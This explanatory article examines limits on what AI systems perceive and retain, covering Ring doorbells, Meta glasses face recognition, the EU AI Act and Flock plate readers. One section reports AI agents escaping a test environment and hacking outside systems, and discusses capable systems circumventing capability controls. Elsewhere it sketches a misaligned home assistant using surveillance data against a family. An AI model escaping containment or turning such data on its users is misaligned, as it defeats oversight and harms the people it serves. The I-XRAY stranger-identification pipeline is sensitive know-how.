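# Limiting what an AI system can perceive and retain as a safety measure

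## What it means to limit what an AI system perceives and keeps

An AI system gets information from its sensors, its users, its stored records of earlier tasks and the data its developers trained it on. One way to make the system safer is to give it less information. A perception limit restricts what the system can take in, for example by leaving out a microphone, blocking a data source or forbidding it to recognise faces. A retention limit restricts what the system or its provider keeps after a task, or for how long. Companies and lawmakers mostly adopt such limits to protect privacy. Some AI safety researchers have proposed very similar limits to reduce the damage a system could do if it came to pursue aims that nobody intended.

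### From the front door to the training set

A home security camera with an AI assistant, such as a Ring video doorbell, films anyone who sets off its motion detector, including couriers, neighbours and other bystanders. The owner can limit what the device captures by masking parts of the view and turning off the audio. The Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review* recommends looking into both.

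The clip then leaves the house, because the doorbell has no storage of its own and the main AI features run on Ring's servers. A maker could instead choose on-device processing, which runs the AI on the user's own hardware so that raw data need not leave it. Ring limits access to the video through an encryption scheme that it is making its default. *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026), Ring's technical paper, describes the scheme. The camera encrypts its video with a key that changes every five minutes. Ring receives a copy of the keys and manages them inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor whose contents even the machine's operator should not be able to read. When the customer has an AI feature switched on, that environment releases a key to the service behind the feature. The service decrypts the clip, runs the model on it and wipes the key from its working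 memory. Once a key is 24 hours old, Ring overwrites the secret behind it with the output of a one-way function, so that nobody can calculate backwards to the key. The customer's phone keeps its own copy. In an optional stricter mode, end-to-end encryption, Ring never receives a key and its models never receive a decrypted frame.

The model's output is mostly text. Amazon's *Use Ring AI Features with Alexa+* gives the example that an Alexa speaker may announce "A pizza delivery man is at the front door". Google's Nest cameras produce similar descriptions, and Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* also describes a written summary of the day every evening and a search box for questions such as "When did the dog walker come by?" These descriptions are a form of memory that is much easier to use than video, because anyone who holds them can search, copy and combine them in seconds.

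A system can also keep face profiles. In written answers published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Ring (2025) said that it removes an unnamed visitor's profile if the camera does not see that person again within the customer's storage period, which it gave as 30 to 180 days. That period is a retention window, the time between recording a piece of data and deleting it. Under this rule, the system deletes the profile of a stranger who passes once but keeps a courier's profile for as long as the courier keeps calling every week. Ring's encryption paper explains in detail when the company loses the keys to a clip, but it sets no date for deleting the text a model has written about the clip, so it is unclear what happens to that text.

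Providers also keep records that the customer cannot see, and they may use customers' data to train models. Ring logs when an owner zooms in on a video or speaks to a visitor, according to a BBC data request that the Mozilla Foundation cites. In 2023 the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, charged that Ring had used customers' videos to train algorithms without their consent. Its proposed order required Ring to delete the models and algorithms as well as the videos, because deleting a clip does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Ring now says it does not train any models on its face recognition data. Ring's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* is vaguer about other data, stating that its datasets may contain personal information "in some cases". A Google spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *Google is using AI to make its Nest security cameras a lot smarter* said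 that the company trains its Gemini models on Nest customers' video only with their explicit consent.

### Misuse now and misuse later

Misuse is harmful use of a system or its data by people, and Ring had many immediate cases of it. The FTC alleged that one employee spent months watching thousands of recordings from female customers' cameras in bedrooms, bathrooms and other intimate spaces. Hackers gained access to the videos, live streams or account profiles of about 55,000 US customers and used some of the cameras' speakers to threaten people, including children. Ring had kept too much video, and it could not establish how many other employees had viewed videos improperly because it had no basic system for recording who watched what.

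Access rules and better passwords give some protection against this sort of misuse, but much less against later misuse, because nobody knows who will hold the data in ten years. When a company is sold, its archives usually go to the new owner. A thief needs to succeed only once while the data exists. Courts can demand records that a company collected for other reasons. Governments also change. Dutch population registers listed people's religion for ordinary administrative purposes, and after the invasion of 1940 the German occupiers used them to find Jews. Frazier and Joseph (2025) argue in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions* that the longer an AI assistant's memories last, the more likely somebody is to misuse, subpoena or breach them.

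Stored data can also become more revealing over time. A few months of doorbell clips used to be partly protected because somebody had to sit and watch them. A model that can describe every clip removes that protection, even for clips recorded before the model existed. Ring's scheme openly allows for this, since a customer who switches on a new feature can have the app send Ring the keys to old recordings. Encryption can also become easier to break, and Ring says it is still exploring ways to protect its key exchange against quantum computers. Gizmodo's *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police* reports that a company spokesperson confirmed Ring will hand over encrypted video files in response to valid legal process. Whoever receives such a file can keep it in case the encryption can later be broken.

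Function creep, the use of data or a system for purposes beyond the one that justified it, can happen without a break-in or a new owner. Ring's Search Party feature uses its cameras to look for lost pets. Critics, including Senator Ed Markey, feared that it could eventually be used to look for people. After a backlash to an advertisement for the feature, Ring dropped a planned link with Flock Safety, a company known for its licence-plate readers. The EFF had asked Ring whether, if the police compelled it, the company could find every camera that had seen a given face. Ring answered "No." That is reassuring about the system as it stood in November 2025, but the face matching runs on Ring's servers, so it seems that the company could build such a search without changing the doorbells.

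Retained data can help investigators, as a kidnapping in early 2026 showed. Nancy Guthrie vanished from her home near Tucson, Arizona, and the sheriff said at first that there was no doorbell video, partly because she had no active subscription. Riddle and Liedtke (2026), in *Law enforcement thought Nancy Guthrie’s smart camera was disconnected*, report that after days of searching, investigators recovered pictures of an armed, masked person at her door from what the FBI's director called "residual data located in backend systems". Google did not explain how. Stacey Higginbotham of Consumer Reports said that the company routinely purges non-subscribers' footage, but that investigators can still get it if they ask before the system overwrites it. If the footage had been promptly and completely deleted, investigators could not have recovered those pictures. The case also shows that a camera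 can leave a good deal of data behind even without a subscription.

### Two claims

Arguments for limits tend to conflate two claims. One is that limits reduce misuse by people, and the other is that they reduce harm from misalignment, which is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend. A misaligned model cannot act on information it never saw or no longer has. Suppose a household's assistant reads the doorbell's descriptions, controls the locks and sends messages. If it ever acted against the family, knowing when the house is empty and who visits whom would help it do so.

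A mild version of the problem can arise even when the AI system is not hostile. Frazier and Joseph imagine an assistant that notices its user goes to the pub after days with more than three hours of meetings. It begins to reserve a table whenever the calendar is full, although the user is trying to drink less. An assistant without that memory would not have made the mistake. In their other example, forgetting causes the harm. A user tells the assistant to forget a peanut allergy, forgets having done so, asks it to order lunch and ends up in hospital.

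A limit that protects privacy may do nothing to contain a misaligned system, or the other way around, so evidence for one claim is not enough to support the other. Ring's 24-hour deletion of keys makes it hard for an employee to browse last month's videos, but it hardly constrains a model that can process each clip soon after the camera records it and save what it finds. A developer could also wipe an agent's memory after every task while storing a full log of everything the agent did. That would limit the model, but a thief or a court could obtain the log. The developer might still be right to keep it, because people need safety logs to find misbehaving models.

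### Two roots of the idea

The claim about misalignment goes back to theoretical work on AI far more capable than today's. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the methods for controlling such a system into capability control, which limits what it can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. He called one form of capability control stunting, which means restricting the system's intellectual faculties or its access to information, for instance by running it on slow hardware with little memory or by limiting the data it receives. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, made a narrower proposal. It suggested blinding an agent to the variables that reveal how its reward is generated, which would make the reward harder to cheat.

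Bostrom doubted that stunting would solve the problem, because a lightly stunted system might be clever enough to find a way around the restriction, while a heavily stunted one would be just another piece of software with little to offer. Rationing information has the further weakness that a sufficiently capable mind can infer a great deal from very little. Bostrom's example was a system that learns about the world and the people who built it by examining its own code and circuits. He concluded that capability control could at best supplement work on the system's motives, which researchers now mostly call alignment.

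How much this dilemma applies to AI systems short of superintelligence depends on their job. A doorbell that describes parcels works just as well without access to its owner's medical history, so a tight limit barely reduces its usefulness. The dilemma is harder to avoid with general-purpose agents, which are valuable because they have access to nearly everything. Evasion is also already a concern. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked outside systems. Agents that can do that can also obtain information that nobody gave them.

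The idea also comes from privacy law, which began with concern about how institutions behave. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US government proposed that people should have a way to stop an organisation that obtained information about them for one purpose from using it for another. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, makes similar limits legal duties. Under its principle of data minimisation, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the stated purpose. Another principle forbids keeping the data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. Both rules apply whether or not the holder means harm. However, both depend heavily on the purpose, which makes them awkward to apply to AI assistants. A thermostat's purpose rules out a microphone in the bedroom, but if an assistant's purpose is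 to help in whatever way the user may want, it is hard to name anything that it rules out.

### How hard a limit is to undo

Much of the danger lies in the future, so it matters how easily somebody could lift a limit once circumstances change. Policies are the weakest limits because new management can revise them quickly, without changing any device in people's homes. Google's and Ring's assurances about training are policies of this kind.

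Limits in software are harder to remove, because somebody must write and ship an update, and outsiders may notice. They still depend on whoever controls the updates. The Mozilla Foundation points out that Ring's doorbells install new firmware automatically, so the company still controls what they do. Ring's encryption scheme is better protected than most software. Ring says that its servers cannot add themselves to the group of devices that hold a camera's keys, and that only the customer's app or browser can add them. The scheme still depends on Ring, however, because Ring writes the app.

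A hardware limit holds until somebody buys and installs a new device. Google's second-generation Nest Hub, a bedside display, tracks sleep with low-power radar, and Google's privacy guide for Nest products states that the feature uses no camera and generates no distinguishable image of the body or face. No update can make a radar sensor take photographs, although better software might infer more from the movements and breathing it detects. New hardware can remove such a limit. A doorbell camera on the front wall cannot film the bedrooms, but *Amazon Ring's New Indoor Surveillance Drone Is Not Compatible with Privacy* (Guariglia and Budington, 2026) describes a flying camera, announced by Ring, that follows preset paths through the house and also takes off when an alarm or sensor is triggered.

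The strongest protection is never to create the data, because then no change of owner, court order or advance in AI can recover it. Deletion is meant to get as close to this as possible, but the Guthrie footage shows that it can fall far short.

A limit can be easy to lift for future data but hard to lift retroactively. If Ring stopped deleting its keys tomorrow, it would gain lasting access to videos recorded from then on, but it couldn't recover the keys it destroyed last month. Similarly, when a customer turns off end-to-end encryption, Ring's servers receive keys only from that moment on. Such limits protect old videos from a future owner, but they offer very little protection against a later policy that lifts them for new videos.

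### Four questions for every case

We can assess any limit by asking what it prevents, which risks remain, what drawbacks it has, and who can check that it works. Ring's end-to-end encryption is a reasonable test case.

It stops Ring's employees and anyone who breaks into its servers from watching the video, and stops Ring's models from processing it. It also stops the police from getting watchable footage from the company.

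They can still go to the owner with a legal order for the same footage, as Consumer Reports notes. The mode does not cover clips that the owner has shared with others, and it is not available on older cameras that cannot encrypt video themselves.

Ring customers who use end-to-end encryption lose most of the camera's intelligent features, including video search, written descriptions and cloud-based alerts. They also lose shared access for other people. Some of these losses result from Ring's decision to run its models on its own servers. Apple's camera storage is also end-to-end encrypted, but MacRumors' *Apple Planning AI Home Security Camera and Service for 2027* (2026) reports that it gains written summaries of motion alerts in iOS 27. Apple does part of that processing on the device, according to Cult of Mac. Customers must pay for one of the larger storage plans to get the summaries.

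The hardest part is checking that these limits are in force. Ring gives customers a tamper-evident log of the devices that join or leave a camera's encryption group, and they can scan a code from one device to another to confirm that no extra device has been added. This is more than most products offer, but both checks run inside Ring's own app, and in the default mode customers have to trust Ring that the keys disappear after 24 hours. Remote attestation, a signed statement from hardware that tells a distant party which software it is running, could in principle give outsiders stronger evidence. Ring uses it only to prove to its own key management system that the hardware is running software Ring has approved.

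## Face recognition on smart glasses and in European law

Meta's Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses have a camera, microphones and an AI assistant in a frame that looks like ordinary eyewear. They can photograph a stranger, but as Meta sells them they cannot identify the stranger. The camera already captures everything a recognition system would need, so the glasses lack only the software, which Meta has not released, and a list of names. European Union law limits face recognition. Some engineers have gone further and built sensors too crude to record a face.

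### How a face becomes a name

A detector finds the faces in a camera image and crops them out. A neural network then turns each crop into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, also called a template or faceprint. Developers train the network to produce vectors that are close together for photographs of the same person and far apart for photographs of different people. The system compares the new vector with a database of stored ones, each linked to a name or profile, and reports a match if the nearest is close enough.

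A face search produces more false matches as the database grows. If the system wrongly matches two different people with probability *p*, a search through *N* other people produces about *Np* false matches. With *p* at one in a million, a search through 1,000 acquaintances gives a false match about once in a thousand searches, while each search through a billion accounts gives about a thousand false matches. The operator can require a closer match, but the system will then miss more of the people it should have found.

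A restriction can remove any step of face recognition. Glasses without a camera capture no faces to search for. If software blurs every face as soon as the detector finds it, the network that converts faces into vectors has little from which to compute a useful one. Deleting that network stops the product from making vectors, but another program can still process the photograph. A ban on collecting faces from the web is meant to prevent the creation of a database to search. The EU's rule on live identification by police leaves all the steps in place but restricts when officers may use the equipment.

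### I-XRAY

In autumn 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed with their project I-XRAY how easily other people can add face recognition to smart glasses sold without it. I-XRAY used an ordinary pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses. The wearer streamed video to Instagram, and a program on a computer detected faces in the stream. It sent each face to PimEyes, a commercial search engine that finds other pictures of the same face on the web. A language model inferred a name from the pages where those pictures appeared. The program then looked up the name on a people-search site, which could provide a home address and phone number, and sent the results to an app on the wearer's phone. In their video the students talk to strangers as if they already knew them. They did not release the code, and they published instructions for opting out of the search services.

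Meta's glasses did only the first step, taking the pictures, which a phone could also have done, though less discreetly. Limiting one product's software therefore does little to restrict what people do with the pictures it takes. An AI agent with a web browser could combine the same services. Training the agent's model not to name faces does little to prevent identification if the developer lets the agent upload pictures to a face search engine.

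The limit on the glasses still has some value. I-XRAY took programming skill and several outside services, whereas a built-in feature would require only a spoken question, and far more people would use it. But the demonstration suggests that it is better to restrict the face search engine than the camera, because neither glasses nor phones can identify a stranger without a large index of faces linked to names.

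### What Meta built and removed

Facebook used face recognition to tag people in photographs until 2021, when Meta retired it over privacy concerns, according to Engadget's *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature* (2026). Meta brought it back on Facebook and Instagram in 2024 to detect faces used in scam advertisements.

In February 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Meta planned to add face recognition to its smart glasses in a feature called Name Tag. According to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses*, an internal document proposed releasing the feature at a conference for the blind before offering it to the general public. Blind people would have good reason to want it, since they cannot see who has walked up to them. In an internal memo, the company also favoured launching in a "dynamic political environment", when civil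 society groups "would have their resources focused on other concerns". Engineers considered two versions, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026). One would recognise only people already connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms, and the other could identify anyone with a public account on a service such as Instagram. The second would be close to a consumer version of I-XRAY, and the false-match problem would be at its worst.

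The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, wrote to the FTC asking it to intervene and calling the technology "dangerous and likely unlawful" (EPIC, 2026). In April, 75 organisations signed a letter urging Meta to abandon the idea, according to virtual.reality.news.

On 4 June WIRED reported that code for the face recognition feature was inside the Meta AI app, which wearers use with their glasses. The app was on 50 million phones, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). The code could turn faces seen through the glasses into biometric signatures, compare them with a database on the phone and alert the wearer to a match. It could also store faces that it did not recognise. Engadget notes that earlier versions of the app included a menu inviting users to "remember the people you met". The feature was dormant,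 and a security researcher who reviewed the code found that it was not sending biometric data to Meta's servers.

EFF confirmed the findings through static analysis, examining the code without running it. An update on 5 June then removed the recognition models, the databases and the code for "Person recognized" alerts. Meta said that it had only been exploring the idea, had shipped nothing to consumers and was "not building a central face database". It would not tell WIRED whether the feature would return, or what it had done with any data from internal tests. Meta has not announced NameTag as a consumer feature since then, according to virtual.reality.news. *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) describes a Meta patent, published in August, for using face recognition to find people in footage and assemble a highlight reel of an evening. The patent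 is weak evidence of a plan, because companies patent many things they never sell.

Outsiders could check this limit because the software ran on customers' phones. They could not have inspected Ring's face matching the same way, since it runs on Ring's servers. The check could soon be out of date, though, because Meta can put the code back in any update. The promise about a central database is also narrower than it may sound, because the version of NameTag that WIRED found did not need one. Each phone would hold its own database. A bystander's faceprint could end up on the phones of many people they had walked past, and the bystander would have no practical way of finding out whose.

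### The recording light

Meta's main protection for bystanders is the capture LED, a white light on the front of the frame that blinks briefly for a photograph and continuously for a video. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) states that the second generation of glasses has a 2 mm light, up from 0.9 mm, and disables capture when the wearer covers the light.

Some wearers responded by damaging the light instead of taping over it. In July 2026 Meta announced that the glasses would also disable the camera if they detected a damaged or destroyed light, and that it would take legal action against people selling tampering services (Meta, 2026). Outlook Business reports that a later update stops a recording if the wearer covers the light partway through. By September Meta had disabled the cameras of thousands of users (Capelouto, 2026). The company estimates that people have tampered with less than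 0.1% of the glasses it has sold. PPC Land describes a California bill, introduced in February 2026, that would make it a crime in some settings to disable the light on a wearable recorder.

If tampering is as rare as Meta estimates, the recording light is working in most cases where bystanders don't know they are being filmed. The evidence on how many people notice it is thin. Tom's Guide's *This is the blink-and-you'll-miss-it sign that Meta glasses are recording* reports that the light is bright enough to notice in daylight but harder to spot without looking directly at the glasses, and its reporter knew what to look for. virtual.reality.news cites a report from the Cognitive Privacy Project that most people either miss the light or take it for a Bluetooth indicator, but doesn't explain how the project found this. The I-XRAY video adds a little evidence, since the strangers in it do not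 seem to realise what is happening even though the glasses light up while streaming.

The light also no longer comes on for every use of the camera. UploadVR reported in 2025 that it did, including for the AI assistant, but Meta changed the rule that July. The light now comes on for photographs, videos and streaming, and stays off when the wearer asks the assistant about something in view. Only the first generation of Ray-Ban Meta glasses, from 2023, still lights up for every use, because of how Meta built the hardware. Meta argues that people would stop noticing a light that blinked through every conversation with the assistant, and that bystanders mostly care about pictures that somebody might keep and share. The first point has some force, because people do learn to ignore constant signals. But a bystander who sees no light can no longer conclude that the camera is off. Kimery (2026) also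 criticises this gap in *Meta’s smart glasses privacy defense falters when AI can use camera*. Under the present rule, a recognition feature that saved nothing to the wearer's gallery could run with the light off.

Meta's *Privacy, built in every pair* states that the system automatically blurs faces and licence plates when the wearer asks the assistant about a scene, and that it does not save those images to the gallery. The gallery is only the wearer's own album, so this does not establish whether Meta keeps the images elsewhere. *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that contractors sometimes review material that users share with Meta AI, after Meta has filtered it to remove identifying information. A lawsuit alleges that workers in Kenya saw wearers' footage of people undressing, using the bathroom and having sex, and blurring faces does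 little to protect people filmed in such private situations.

The *Financial Times* reported in July 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, that Meta was testing prototype "super-sensing" glasses that would record audio continuously and take a photograph every few seconds, so that the wearer could later ask what they had seen or heard. Neither Meta nor the wearer would keep or have access to the raw recordings, and executives have discussed leaving the recording light off. The plans may change, but as described they would use a limit on keeping raw data to justify much wider perception. An assistant that can answer questions about the whole day must still keep some information from it.

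In September 2026 Meta also announced Ray-Ban glasses with no camera, which handle music, calls and AI functions through audio. They start at $349, and TechSpot's *Meta's new smart glasses skip the cameras* (2026) gives 13 October as the shipping date. Leaving out the camera is a hardware limit and so a much firmer one. Bystanders don't have to interpret a light, although from across a room they still have to know which model they are looking at. Without a camera, the glasses can't read a sign or menu aloud to a wearer who cannot see it, and they still have microphones.

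### Article 5 of the AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits a short list of practices outright. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and four of them concern what AI systems may perceive or infer about people's bodies.

The first prohibits AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV footage. "Untargeted" means gathering whatever faces turn up rather than looking for pictures of a particular person. This ban comes closest to addressing the weakness I-XRAY exposed. It would apply less clearly to a Meta feature that recognised Instagram users, because a company that already hosts people's photographs may not need to scrape them.

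Article 5 also bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer may not use a camera to judge whether staff look bored, but a system that detects a tired lorry driver is lawful because the Act does not count fatigue as an emotion. Shops may still try to infer their customers' emotions, subject to other rules. The ban on biometric categorisation covers systems that use data about a person's body to deduce their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. It does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets.

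Legislators fought longest over the fourth entry, which bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. "Remote" means that the system identifies people without their active involvement, usually from a distance. The ban has three exceptions:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people;
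- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, a member state must first pass a law allowing such use. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get permission from a court or an independent authority whose decision binds them. In an emergency they can begin at once, but they must apply for permission within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop and delete the data. The entry restricts only use, so companies may still sell the equipment.

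For most offenders, the maximum penalty is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far to fine its own public bodies, so fines are a weaker threat to the police. Outsiders will also find it hard to check what officers do, because law enforcement systems are listed in a non-public section of the EU's register.

Earlier data protection cases suggest that European rules may also be hard to enforce against foreign companies. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that had scraped more than 30 billion photographs for its face search service, €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and called the decision unlawful. Regulators can't easily collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe, or summon its staff if none of them work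 there.

The ban on live identification does not apply to a private person wearing glasses, but other rules make a product like NameTag difficult to sell in Europe. The Act classes remote biometric identification as high-risk, which places duties on its makers. The General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids processing biometric data to identify somebody unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, which a passer-by has not given. The regulation exempts purely personal activities, but in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held in Ryneš, a case about a Czech homeowner, that filming the public street with a household camera was not purely personal.

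### Live and later identification

The rules are much looser when the police run the same search on stored footage. In 2023 the European Parliament wanted to ban live identification entirely and to allow later identification only for serious crimes and with a judge's permission. The final text regulates later identification as high-risk. Police searching for a suspect must get authorisation within 48 hours of starting, but they need none to make an initial identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. The Act also bans untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of crime or a missing person.

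There are arguments for treating live identification differently from identification in recordings. Live identification lets officers stop people on the spot because of a match that may be false and that nobody has reviewed. Investigators working from a recording have time to check the match and seek a judge's approval. They also usually start with a crime that has already happened, whereas a live system scans everyone who walks past in case one of them is on a list.

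But if the main harm is the loss of anonymity, the delay hardly helps. Someone deciding whether to attend a protest has as much reason to fear being identified a week later as being identified on the spot. A search of stored footage can also reveal more than a live search, because it can trace a person's movements as far back as the footage goes.

The EU AI Act counts identification as real-time if it happens "without a significant delay", and includes short delays so that nobody can evade the rule by waiting briefly. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera captured them. On that reading, police can record a march, wait until everyone has gone home, and then run the faces through the same database under the looser rules for later identification.

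In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and the police to use face recognition to identify people who attended anyway, an offence punishable by a fine. The police send images to a forensic institute, which compares them with official photographs. This looks like later identification, but civil liberties groups argued that the institute could return results fast enough to count as real-time. Article 5 would then forbid the practice, because attending a march is not on the list of serious crimes. If it does count as later identification, the ban on searches with no link to a crime should stop it, because attending was a minor offence. However, that safeguard belongs to the rules for high-risk systems, which had not yet taken effect when the march went ahead in June 2025.

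The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to a start date of December 2027 for this category. The deal left the biometric bans in place and added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Until the high-risk rules apply, later identification by police depends mainly on national law and on an older EU directive that allows police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary.

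### Sensors that cannot record a face

Laws and software both leave a working camera in place. An engineer can instead choose a sensor that records too little for face recognition. A depth sensor measures how far away each point in a scene is, and a thermal sensor measures heat. A very low-resolution camera may record a whole person in a few dozen pixels. An engineer can also shape a lens to blur the scene before the light reaches the chip, so that the camera never creates a sharp image. In *Learning Privacy-preserving Optics for Human Pose Estimation* (2021), Hinojosa, Niebles and Arguello designed such a lens together with a neural network, so that the blur hid people's identifying features but still allowed the positions of their limbs to be worked out.

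The type of sensor matters less than how much detail it records. Apple's Face ID unlocks a phone partly by measuring the depth of a face, and researchers have matched detailed thermal images to ordinary photographs. Blurring can also hide less than it appears to. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016), McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov trained neural networks on blurred and pixelated pictures of known people, and the networks could often recognise the same people in new obscured pictures.

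Some tasks can be done almost as well with less detail. In *Human Pose Estimation on Privacy-Preserving Low-Resolution Depth Images*, Srivastav, Gangi and Padoy (2019) studied how to track the poses of operating theatre staff from depth images. They reduced the images from 640 × 480 pixels to 64 × 48, a hundredth as many. Their system performed about as well on the small images as a comparable one did on the full-size images. For full protection, a hospital would need to install a sensor with that low resolution instead of shrinking the images in software.

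Filtering ordinary video in software tends to give a more modest gain in privacy. Fioresi, Dave and Shah (2023) trained a filter, TeD-SPAD, for surveillance systems that look for unusual events such as fights and burglaries. The filter reduced accuracy at detecting these events by less than 4%. It reduced another model's ability to predict private attributes, such as skin colour and gender, by about 32%, which left most of that information predictable.

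A sensor that cannot see faces may still identify people. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2019) built mID, a system that uses a cheap radar to record each person as a sparse cloud of moving points. It tracked people with a median error of 16 centimetres and correctly identified which of 12 people it was tracking 89% of the time. Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) built BFId, which needs no dedicated sensor. It records the unencrypted signals that devices send to help a Wi-Fi router aim its transmissions. These signals change as a body moves through them, and the system identified the right person among 197 participants almost every time.

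Both systems follow the same steps as face recognition but use a body's movements or its effect on radio waves instead of a face. They worked because the researchers had already recorded the same people and labelled the recordings. An employer or a family could do that too, so these sensors do not guarantee anonymity among people who use a building every day. They give a stranger in the street much more protection, because the web has billions of photographs of faces, many with names, but no comparable searchable collection of named radar recordings.

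## Licence-plate cameras and shorter retention

Licence plates are meant to be read, and the government keeps the register that links each one to an owner. Plate readers have to identify cars to be useful, so the debate over them is mostly about how long police may keep the records and who may search them. The best-known American supplier is Flock Safety, founded in 2017. It runs more than 120,000 cameras across 49 states and has 6,000 police agencies as customers, according to The Next Web's *Flock Safety cuts data retention to seven days* (2026).

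Each camera photographs passing vehicles. Software reads the plate and stores it with the time, the place, and the vehicle's make, model and colour. If the plate is on a watch list, officers get an alert at once. They can also search the stored records, and Flock does not require a warrant. Flock's AI recognises what a vehicle looks like, so officers can search without a plate number, for example for any white minivan with bumper stickers. Agencies can share their records with one another, so an officer in one town can often follow a car into other states.

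### The move to seven days

Flock used to delete records after 30 days unless a customer or a law set another period. On 13 August 2026, its chief executive, Garrett Langley, announced a seven-day default. The announcement came less than two weeks after a *Washington Post* investigation into police misuse, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026).

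The new default applies to very few customers so far. Existing customers keep their current retention periods, as Langley (2026) states in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, and every community can still choose its own. Flock Safety's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers* (2026) confirms that the default covers only new law enforcement customers, which excludes the shops and other businesses that use the cameras. Langley also told Bloomberg that the company rarely adds new cities. The default's effect therefore depends mostly on whether existing police customers choose to switch. Some may do so to save money, since Flock has at least sometimes charged extra for longer retention, according to EFF (2026).

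The main exception is Evidence Mode, which preserves records for an active investigation. Langley's post describes detectives saving specific data, but Flock says more broadly elsewhere that when an officer ties a search to a case number, "that data is preserved". In *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*, a response from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Chad Marlow (2026) quotes this line and warns that the feature could keep more data than before. Flock will require a case code for nearly every police search by the end of 2026. If each coded search automatically preserved its results, ordinary police work would build up a second archive exempt from the seven-day limit.

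### The arithmetic

If cameras record at a steady rate and the system deletes every record on time, the number of records it holds is

stock = recording rate × retention window.

If cameras photograph a car 10 times a day, a 30-day archive holds 300 sightings of it and a seven-day archive holds 70, which is 77% fewer. Flock's cameras make about 20 billion scans a month, so the network would hold about 20 billion records if every customer kept them for 30 days and about 4.7 billion if every customer kept them for seven.

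The size of an archive depends as much on the recording rate as on the retention period. If the number of scans rose a little more than fourfold, a seven-day archive would be as large as the old 30-day one. Britain's police network has only about 12,700 cameras and records roughly 60 million plates a day, but police keep the records for 12 months. Its archive therefore holds about 22 billion records, slightly more than Flock's whole network would hold at 30 days.

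With a month of sightings, an officer can see where somebody goes every Sunday and which appointments they keep every fortnight. A week of sightings shows each weekly habit only once and will usually miss a monthly clinic visit. This limits an officer who searches once, but one who searches at least every seven days and notes the results misses nothing from then on. Searches over *D* days cover *D* + 30 days of the driver's movements under the old window and *D* + 7 under the new one, a difference of 23 days however long the tracking lasts.

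### Would it have stopped the abuses?

The *Post* found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using plate readers for unauthorised purposes, and 46 of those cases involved Flock. In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officer was spying on a partner, a former partner, that person's new partner or a woman he wanted to meet.

The police chief of Braselton, Georgia, looked up the plates of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times. He searched for the former girlfriend's car for about 13 months, until August 2025, and sometimes texted her about an errand within minutes of a search. Agents arrested him that November. A seven-day retention window would not have prevented this, because he mostly wanted to know where she was at that moment. By the formula above, it would have reduced the period he could see from about 425 days to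 about 402.

In May 2026 the police in Little Rock, Arkansas, fired an officer after an audit found that he had searched for his ex-girlfriend's plates 28 times in 10 days. *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that opposes warrantless plate searches, lists the case among many others. The shorter window would have made more difference here, because he could have seen 17 days of her movements instead of 40, but he could still have followed her throughout those 10 days.

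In a third case, prosecutors charged an officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, with misconduct in office in January 2026. According to an affidavit, he had searched Flock to find out if his girlfriend at the time had visited a clinic about ending her pregnancy. He has pleaded not guilty, though according to a criminal complaint he admitted searching for her vehicle and labelling the searches as "welfare" checks. A seven-day retention limit would have kept him from finding any clinic visit only if he searched more than a week after it, and a suspicious partner could easily search sooner.

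Local officers have also searched Flock's network on behalf of federal immigration agents, as 404 Media reported in *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network* (May 2025). By November, some states that limit cooperation with immigration enforcement were finding that federal agencies had mined their local plate data, according to NPR's *Some sanctuary states discover feds mining local license plate data* (2025). A seven-day retention window would not have stopped any of these searches, although each would have returned less. Agents trying to find someone usually care most about the latest sightings, which a shorter window would still keep.

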